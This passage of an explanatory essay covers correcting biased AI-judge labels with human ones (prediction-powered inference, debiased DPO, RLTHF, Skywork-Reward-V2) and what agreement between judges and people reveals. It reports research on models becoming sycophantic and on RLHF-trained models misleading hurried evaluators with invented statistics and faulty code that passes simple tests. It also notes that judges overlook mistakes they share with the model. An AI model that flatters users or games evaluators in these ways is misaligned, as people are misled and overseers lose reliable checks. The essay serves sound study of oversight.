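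λ = Cov(Z, Ẑ) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(Ẑ)],

where the covariance measures how far the judge's choices track people's. In the example, the results are:

| Disagreement | Best λ | Corrected win rate | Standard error, human labels alone | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 61.2% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 35% | 0.25 | 60.5% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

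With 20% disagreement, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 730 human labels alone. With 35%, it is as precise as one from about 530, so the 10,500 AI labels replace about 30 human labels. The AI labels would cost about $21 at the price that Bansal and colleagues paid in 2024. That is more than the $6 or so that 30 crowdworker labels would cost at 18 cents each, but using the AI labels would save a modest amount if each human label were a careful comparison costing $2 to $3.

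This approach is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for fields such as astronomy and genomics, where measurements are so expensive that researchers can make only a few, but a machine-learning system can predict many more. Their confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the system that makes the predictions, and are narrower when the predictions are more accurate.

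Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive a rule of thumb from the weighted version. When AI labels vastly outnumber human ones, the share of human labels that a judge saves is about the square of the correlation between its labels and people's. If the judge and people each choose the first response half the time and agree on a share a of pairs, the correlation is 2a − 1. A judge therefore saves about 16% of the human labels if it agrees with people on 70% of pairs, about 36% if it agrees on 80%, and about 64% if it agrees on 90%.

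Mistakes in people's labels also limit the savings. If even a flawless judge matches any one person on only 80% of pairs because of these mistakes, it saves only 36% of the labels. A judge that reliably chose the opposite of what people chose would save as much as one that reliably agreed, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of machine translations, in which people and automatic metrics scored the output of competing systems. When they resampled the data, their savings measure closely tracked the actual savings.

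In practice, λ has to be estimated from the same small sample as the correction, so the guarantee holds only approximately. The standard error formula also requires a sample large enough for its estimates to be accurate.

### Correcting the training loss

A corrected win rate is a single number, whereas training needs a correction that depends on what the responses contain. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss and call the result debiased DPO, or DDPO. If ℓ(π; Z) is the DPO loss on a pair with label Z, the corrected loss is

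L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π; Ẑ) − (1/n) Σ w × [ℓ(π; Ẑ) − ℓ(π; Z)].

The left-hand sum is the ordinary DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs. The right-hand sum uses the pairs with both human and AI labels to estimate how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones. The weight w is 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets.

Suppose the model being trained scores the long reminder 1 point above the short one, but a person chose the short one and the AI judge chose the long one. The loss is 0.31 with the AI label and 1.31 with the human label. The first minus the second is −1, so subtracting this difference adds 1 to the total. Each disagreement adds the model's current score gap in favour of the judge's choice, and pairs on which the labels agree add nothing. Training can reduce the total by shrinking these gaps, which pushes the model away from whatever the judge overvalues.

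In the earlier example, the judge chose the longer response 75% of the time and people chose it 55% of the time, so AI labels gave a reward gap of 1.10 instead of 0.20. The correction removes the 20-point difference, and the reward gap after training is 0.20.

Mixing the two kinds of label doesn't have this effect. With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human ones, the longer response wins in 74% of the combined labels, and the gap falls only from 1.10 to 1.05. More AI labels would move it back towards 1.10, because they average out the judge's random mistakes but don't reduce its systematic bias. Counting every human label 20 times would give the two sources equal weight, but the gap would still be 0.62. Lee and colleagues also saw no clear gain over human labels alone when they pooled the two sources.

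The DDPO algorithm is short:

1. Run the AI judge on the human-labelled pairs, so that each carries both labels.
2. Calculate w for each of these pairs. If nobody knows the probabilities of the model that wrote the responses, estimate them on a separate part of the data.
3. Subtract the weighted difference in loss from the DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs.
4. Train the model on the result by gradient descent.

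The weight corrects for doubly labelled pairs whose responses came from a different model than those in the AI-labelled set. For each response, it divides the probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses by the probability under the model that wrote the doubly labelled ones, then multiplies the two ratios for the pair. These ratios can be extreme for long responses. If the first model gives each token of a 100-token response 5% more probability than the second does, the ratio for that response is about 130, and a few pairs could dominate the correction. A developer can avoid this problem by having people label a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs.

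### What the method assumes

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible, under four assumptions. People's labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that some version of the trained model can represent. The probabilities and weights must stay clear of zero. The family of possible models can't be too complex, which they measure with a number v. Finally, the judge and people must disagree with a probability of at most about ν. The shortfall is then at most of the order of

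(1 / βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)],

where ε is the lower limit on the probabilities and weights. The middle term shows why a good judge reduces the need for human labels. Cutting the disagreement from 40% to 10% reduces that term as much as quadrupling the number of human labels. The formula leaves out constants, however, so it can't show whether the AI labels help at all at a given rate of disagreement. In the win-rate example, they stopped helping at 24% unless the developer gave them less weight.

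The corrected loss also has a practical weakness, because a term proportional to a score gap has no lower limit. A model that memorised the pairs on which the labels disagree could keep reducing its loss by widening those gaps in favour of the responses people preferred. The limit on complexity rules this out in theory, but in practice a developer would have to stop training early or check the model on other human labels.

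### Results on sentiment, summaries and dialogue

Xia and colleagues started from datasets with labels they treated as correct and flipped 40% of them at random to imitate AI labels. They restored the correct labels on a random 20% of the pairs, which became the doubly labelled set. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone, summarise Reddit posts, and answer single questions from Anthropic's data. They trained a 125-million-parameter model for the reviews and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for the other two tasks.

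Each figure below is a win rate. For sentiment, the opponent was the starting model and a sentiment classifier chose the winner. In the next two rows, the opponents were responses from the dataset and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. These are the results with little randomness in the models' writing:

| Task | Starting model | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
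| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On summaries and dialogue, DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between mixed labels and correct ones. But random flips are noise that doesn't favour long responses or any other trait. A smaller β can partly make up for such noise, and the researchers used default settings throughout, so a better-tuned DPO might have come closer.

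The bottom row is a better test of bias. There, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels, and the much larger Qwen3-30B replaced people as both labeller and judge of the results. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs, and their disagreements probably reflected consistent differences as well as noise. DDPO closed only about 60% of the gap.

The experiments leave out a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels. DDPO clearly beat the mixture, but DPO on the human-labelled pairs alone might have done just as well. With 40% of the AI labels flipped, the rule of thumb from Gao and colleagues implies that the AI labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 4% if each response won half the time. The full, unweighted correction could even add more noise than information, as it did in the win-rate example.

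The other method in the paper, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), directly trains a model to raise the probability that people prefer its responses to those of a reference model, without needing the Bradley–Terry model. During training, the model writes new responses, and the AI judge estimates how often they would beat the reference model's. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, weighted toward responses that the current model is likely to write. The remaining error depends partly on the product of the errors in the judge's probabilities and in the estimate of which model wrote the human-labelled responses, so accuracy in one limits the harm from errors in the other.

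On sentiment, DIPO reached a win rate of 87.4%, compared with 79.9% for the same method on mixed labels and 96.4% on correct labels. On summaries, it reached 71.7%, compared with 66.2% on mixed labels and 85.3% on correct labels. A simpler method that trains on fixed pairs without any correction reached 86.8% on sentiment and 73.1% on summaries, so DIPO brought little benefit over it. Language models replaced human labellers on these tasks because DIPO needs labels for new responses during training.

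### Sending people the labels most likely to be wrong

DDPO leaves the AI judge's mistakes in the dataset and offsets them in the total. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead try to find the mistakes and have people correct them. In their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, they train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for every pair. They then rank the training pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the response GPT-4o chose.

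A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero means the reward model couldn't fit the label, which suggests a hard pair or a mistake. The researchers flip the labels with the most negative gaps without human review, and people label the pairs with the next lowest gaps. The researchers then train the next reward model on these human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with large gaps. They leave out many pairs in between, whose labels are barely more reliable than chance. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

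In Anthropic's data, adding human labels on 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on held-out human labels from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These accuracies are surprisingly high, since people agreed with one another on only about 70% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs when Bansal and colleagues relabelled them. The test pairs were probably clearer or the labels cleaner than usual, so ordinary data may need a larger share of human labels.

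The experiment also shows that simply adding a few human labels does little. The researchers report that targeted labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's data 15.9 times as much as the same number of randomly placed ones, which implies a gain of only about 1 point for the random labels. Without the repetition and the removal of doubtful AI labels, even targeted human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

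Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train models on each set of labels, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging their responses against the starting model's:

| Labels used for training | Anthropic's data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with a few random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

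The targeted method beat even the full set of human labels. The researchers attribute this to removing noisy labels, which is plausible. But an AI judged the results, so human evaluators would have to confirm them before a developer could conclude that 6% of the labels work better than the full set.

Targeting can miss biases that the reward model learns from the AI labels. If GPT-4o consistently favours long responses, the reward model learns to favour them too, and it gives a large gap to pairs in which the longer response wrongly won. These pairs look reliable, so targeting doesn't send them to people. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the pairs with large gaps, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that would be fewer than 100, which is enough to detect a badly written prompt but not a moderate bias.

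A developer also can't reuse targeted labels for the win-rate correction. Suppose a judge overstates A's win rate by 30 points on the hardest fifth of the pairs and by 2.5 points on the rest, or 8 points on average. If people label only the hard pairs, the developer would subtract 30 points from the judge's overall win rate of, say, 70% and get 40% instead of 62%. Labelling a separate random sample, even a small one, avoids this mistake.

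### Verifying a small set and letting models label the rest

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Skywork used human labels to guide AI judges on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million public response pairs, most of them written by language models, and kept 26 million after checking the labels.

They began with eight rounds of joint work by people and models. People verified a set of "gold" pairs, and a reward model trained on AI-labelled "silver" pairs predicted the gold labels. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. Several language models labelled these, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the researchers combined their answers. The new labels went into the silver set for the next round. Because the search started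 from the reward model's mistakes on human labels, it could find a bias that the model shared with the judges. RLTHF would tend to miss such a bias.

Without human help, two reward models then checked the remaining millions of pairs, and language models relabelled those whose original labels looked wrong. One reward model was trained only on gold labels, and the other was the best from the earlier rounds. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. With two older reward models doing the same job, agreement was 71% and 60%.

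The paper reports that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The true number may be much lower, since the paper also reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

By the eighth round, a reward model trained on the human-guided data, including flipped labels, averaged 83.0 on the benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for the same procedure without human labels and 72.2 for the original unchecked labels. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

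Much of that benefit depended on what information and tools the annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model's average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and written criteria for each pair, both produced by language models, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Liu and colleagues at Skywork still count these as human labels because a person made the final decision.

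This help from AI makes the gold labels better for training but worse as an independent check on AI judges. Language models that saw gold examples matched the gold labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched only 81% and 76%. Part of the models' lead may come from similar models having helped produce the gold labels. Annotators also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the gold set provides little evidence about the pairs that divide people most.

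The finding that AI filtering alone adds nothing may not hold for newer judges. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the researchers couldn't afford to label everything with the strongest reasoning models available in 2025. A combined vote of all their judges, including the newer models added in the final rounds, averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as their 8-billion-parameter reward model (85.8).

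## What agreement and disagreement show about alignment

Correcting AI labels with human ones makes sense only if the human labels are right. Developers collect both to train a model that does what people want, a goal they call alignment. Agreement between an AI judge and people is only indirect evidence of progress towards that goal, because they can agree for bad reasons, and some of their disagreements are reasonable.

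### Why a judge and a person might agree

If an AI judge matches people's labels on 75% of pairs, it may have learned what people want, the pairs may have been easy, or the judge and the people may both have followed a surface cue, such as length or a confident tone.

Researchers can check whether the pairs were easy by grouping them by how strongly people agree with one another. A judge that matched people on 90% of 600 pairs with strong human agreement and 52.5% of 400 close pairs would average 75%, despite doing little better than chance on the close ones. The persuasion data from Bamberger and colleagues shows a mild version of this pattern. Across 50 pairs, GPT-5-mini matched the majority more often when people agreed more strongly, with a correlation of 0.30. Most of the effect came from arguments that the judge had placed far apart in its own earlier comparisons.

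Reliance on a surface cue, such as length or tone, is hard to detect because the cue often accompanies quality. A high agreement rate can also reflect either a shared bias or good judgement. When answers can be checked, researchers can look at pairs in which the worse response has the cue. They can also change only a response's length or tone and ask both labellers again. If both change their preference, they were probably following the cue.

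The judge is more likely to have learned what people want if it still matches their choices on close pairs and on pairs where the cue favours the worse response. Even then, it has learned what people choose, which is sometimes the wrong response.

### When people prefer the wrong response

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human labels contribute to it. They had GPT-4 mark how the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on 23 traits, then fitted a regression to predict the human label from those differences. With the other traits held equal, a single trait changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was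 consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions. In each test a user stated one, and the responses either agreed convincingly or corrected the user. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections to agreeing responses, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

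These rates come from a stress test, so they aren't typical. The researchers had chosen each agreeing response from 4,096 candidates by taking the one a similar reward model scored highest. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% figure may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. The Claude 2 reward model had also learned from AI labels for harmlessness, so its errors don't come only from people.

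Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. Optimizing against this reward model with best-of-n selection reduced two of them, while optimizing against it with reinforcement learning increased two.

A larger analysis suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and more selective. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether the user's claim in each conversation was valid and how far each response went along with it. On two sets of test examples, its verdicts matched people's 92% and 93% of the time. The researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable:

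| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who are right. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because its voters clearly favoured responses that agreed with invalid moral claims. Arena voters write the instructions themselves, whereas the annotators for Community Alignment came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) conjecture that people who label responses to their own questions reward agreement more, because they share the misconceptions in those questions. The Arena figure is consistent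 with this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the three datasets also differ in their instructions and responses.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for AI feedback because it could avoid annotators' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the criteria an AI judge uses, such as supportiveness or social harmony, can also reward agreement. They searched for 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses and trained Llama 3.2 3B on rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each one. Emphasizing the value raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 points relative to suppressing it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows how an AI judge could teach sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

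### When a model convinces people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and ten minutes to check each program. The researchers knew which were correct because several people had settled the reading questions without a time limit and a full set of tests had checked the programs.

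| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The two right-hand columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Evaluators spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that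 evaluators tried.

In three minutes, an evaluator reading 240 words a minute could read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,800 words) and would have to rely on the model's argument for the rest.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found faults in the experiment's code. The reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't tell whether it was correct. The code also cut the passages so short that the model in training couldn't have worked out the answers to about 87% of questions. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using complete passages, the newer Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

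They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests conflicts with this. When they restored the faults and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

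Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that products trained on users' feedback have done so. They dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and their objection makes the figures from Wen and colleagues a poor estimate of its strength. The human results still show that hurried evaluators approve wrong answers more often when those answers are better argued. If people can't check a response, their label may reflect how persuasive it was, and an AI judge influenced by the same arguments could give the same label.

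### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

An AI judge's approval is useful only if the judge notices mistakes that the other model missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65.3% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The paper's measure uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their final answers.

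Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

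A judge's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the judge shares the model's misconceptions. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. About 5% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Now suppose half of the wrong answers come from misconceptions that the judge shares. The judge will accept all of these and 20% of the other wrong answers, so about 14% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

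Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the similarity measurements used multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for today's judges or for choices between long responses. The study also shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities. The finding still gives developers a reason to distrust a judge's approval of a similar model on questions that people haven't checked.

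### When the judge is right and people are wrong

If people approve some wrong answers because they can't check them, an AI judge that rejects those answers is right to disagree, but doing so lowers its agreement rate. Suppose two programs pass the three simple tests a person tries, but the shorter one crashes on long inputs. If the person prefers the shorter program and the judge prefers the one that works, the judge's choice counts as a mistake when it is scored against the person's label.

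Evidence from outside the two labels can show which of them is right:

| Evidence | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Mathematics, code, facts in a supplied text | They may cover only part of what makes a response good |
| Expert adjudication | Medicine, law and other specialist subjects | Experts may want different things from ordinary users |
| Longer human review | Long or complicated responses | It costs more and doesn't settle differences in taste |

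Adjudicators should decide without knowing which label came from the AI, because a confident explanation from the judge could persuade them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used blind adjudication to test two AI judges, GPT-6 Astra and JEV, which passes on cases when it is unsure. An annotator re-examined every question, out of 990, that either judge got wrong according to the benchmark, plus a control sample that both got right. On JudgeBench, the final human decisions favoured GPT-6 in 57 of the 69 cases where the judges disagreed, and JEV in only one. On RewardBench, they favoured GPT-6 in 17 of 29 cases and JEV in 5, and were indecisive in the other 7. Most of these disagreements therefore came from one judge's mistake rather than from errors in the benchmark's labels.

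These disagreements were between two AI judges, so they don't show how often an AI judge is right when it disagrees with a person. The procedure also wasn't fully independent of AI, because a language model rated the cases too, and a human adjudicator stepped in only where the model and the annotator differed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* warns that such a model may share the judges' weaknesses.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines disagreements that include the dataset's own label, which makes it closer to a comparison between people and AI. The study collected up to 100 cases in which that label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash weren't unanimous. Two researchers labelled the cases separately, then discussed them with the models' answers in view. Seeing those answers can help the researchers recognize an error that a model caught, but it can also sway their final decision.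 They didn't review cases on which the label and both models agreed, so any mistake shared by all three stays in the dataset.

Suppose people and a judge disagree on 300 of 1,000 pairs. Adjudicators review 100 of the disagreements and find that the judge was right in 40. They also review 100 of the 700 agreements and find that both were wrong in 10. The judge's estimated accuracy is (120 + 630) / 1,000, or 75%, and people's is (180 + 630) / 1,000, or 81%. If the developer had skipped the review of agreements and assumed they were all correct, the estimates would have been 82% and 88%. The gap is 6 points either way, because a shared mistake lowers both accuracies equally. A developer who only wants to know which source is better can therefore review only the disagreements.

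### How a small gap grows in training

Average agreement can understate the harm from a judge's bias, because training removes the differences between responses that people and the judge agree about and leaves the ones they disagree about. Suppose half of a starting model's responses are good, half are bad, and one in ten of each kind flatters the user. People and the judge both score a good response 2 points above a bad one, but the judge adds half a point for flattery and people subtract half a point. If each prefers the response with the higher score, they agree on 85% of the pairs that differ in quality or flattery, because most of those pairs differ in quality.

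Training on the judge's scores with a KL penalty β of 0.5 raises the share of good responses from 50% to 98%, but it also raises the share of flattering ones from 10% to 23%. Training on people's scores would have cut that share to 4%. Agreement between the judge and people falls from 85% on the original responses to 9% on the trained model's, because nearly all the responses are now good and most of the remaining differences are in flattery. With a β of 0.1, 94% of the responses would flatter the user.

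The bias can also affect so few pairs that the average agreement rate barely changes. Suppose 5% of instructions contain a false belief, and on those, people choose a correction 60% of the time while the judge chooses agreement 60% of the time. A judge that shared people's preference would have an overall agreement rate only 0.2 points higher, and measuring a rate that precisely would take about 200,000 pairs. But if the starting model agrees with the false belief half the time, training on the judge's labels with a β of 0.1 raises that to 98%, whereas training on people's labels would lower it to 2%.

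Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule behind such examples. Sycophancy on an instruction rises exactly when responses that agree with the user have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than responses that correct the user, where r is the reward. Under mild training, it rises when the agreeing responses have a higher average reward. If a reward model fits people's preferences perfectly, the difference between the two average rewards depends only on pairs that put an agreeing response against a correcting one. Thousands of other pairs can raise the average agreement rate between human and AI labels without affecting this difference.

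Counting how often each kind of response wins also isn't enough to tell which kind the reward favours, because the reward depends on log-odds. If agreeing with a false belief wins 55% of the time on nine pairs but only 10% on a tenth, it wins slightly more than half the time overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with unusually high rewards could still shift the model towards agreement. The result also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with the false belief.

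Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored the responses. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less so on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall.

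A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that prevents any increase in sycophancy. They didn't test the penalty. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the model could learn to fool during training. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows which beliefs are false.

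### Whose label should prevail

Suppose a user asks whether a seriously flawed business plan is sound. Most annotators prefer an encouraging response, but the AI judge prefers one that explains the flaw. Which label the developer should use depends on what human preferences are meant to represent.

One view is that people's choices define the target. Calderon and colleagues build this view into their test for replacing annotators, in which the best possible judge always predicts the majority vote. On this view, the judge has mislabelled the business plan. The main objection is that people often approve wrong answers, as the evaluators did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A defender can reply that the problem is whom the developer asked and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative annotators and a better balance of valid and invalid claims. These changes improve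 human labels without letting the judge overrule them. In Community Alignment, people already tended to prefer responses that didn't go along with invalid moral claims.

Another view is that human choices are fallible evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. Wen and colleagues distinguish what developers truly want from what hurried evaluators approve, and say that experts without time limits usually determine what developers truly want. Sharma and colleagues call for training methods that go beyond unaided ratings by non-experts. On this view, the annotators' choice counts only if they would make it again after learning about the flaw.

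Somebody has to decide what people would endorse, and a developer could overrule annotators and present its own opinion as their better judgement. Buyl and colleagues point out that courts develop precedents slowly, and that other judges can review and correct them. A preference label doesn't record how the annotator weighed the principles, and training can spread that judgement to millions of conversations at once. Buyl and colleagues therefore want developers to measure and document how annotators resolve conflicts between principles. A developer can also let annotators correct themselves by showing them the flaw and asking again. That works when they missed a fact, but Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that some people form a preference only while answering, so a second answer may be no more genuine than the first.

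A third view is that there is no single human preference to match. For example, some users may want encouragement about their business plan, while others may want criticism. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) traces this view to Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement among annotators can reflect different interpretations rather than mistakes, and to Davani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that majority votes can erase differences between annotators.

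*Whose Gold?* (2026) shows how much agreement between human and AI labels can depend on who the human labellers are. It compared the majority choices of crowdworkers and experts with those of three AI judges. Where the two majorities differed, Qwen3.6-35B matched the crowd on 46.3% of items, the experts on 34.0% and neither on 19.7%. The other two judges also leaned towards the crowd. This may be because open models often learn from preference labels by paid crowdworkers, though the study didn't test this. A developer who validated one of these judges against crowdworkers would report higher agreement than one who validated it against experts.

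A model has to give one response even when its users' preferences differ, but its developer can still keep every annotator's label instead of only the majority label, use repeated labels to separate lasting differences from noise, and disclose how it combines the labels.
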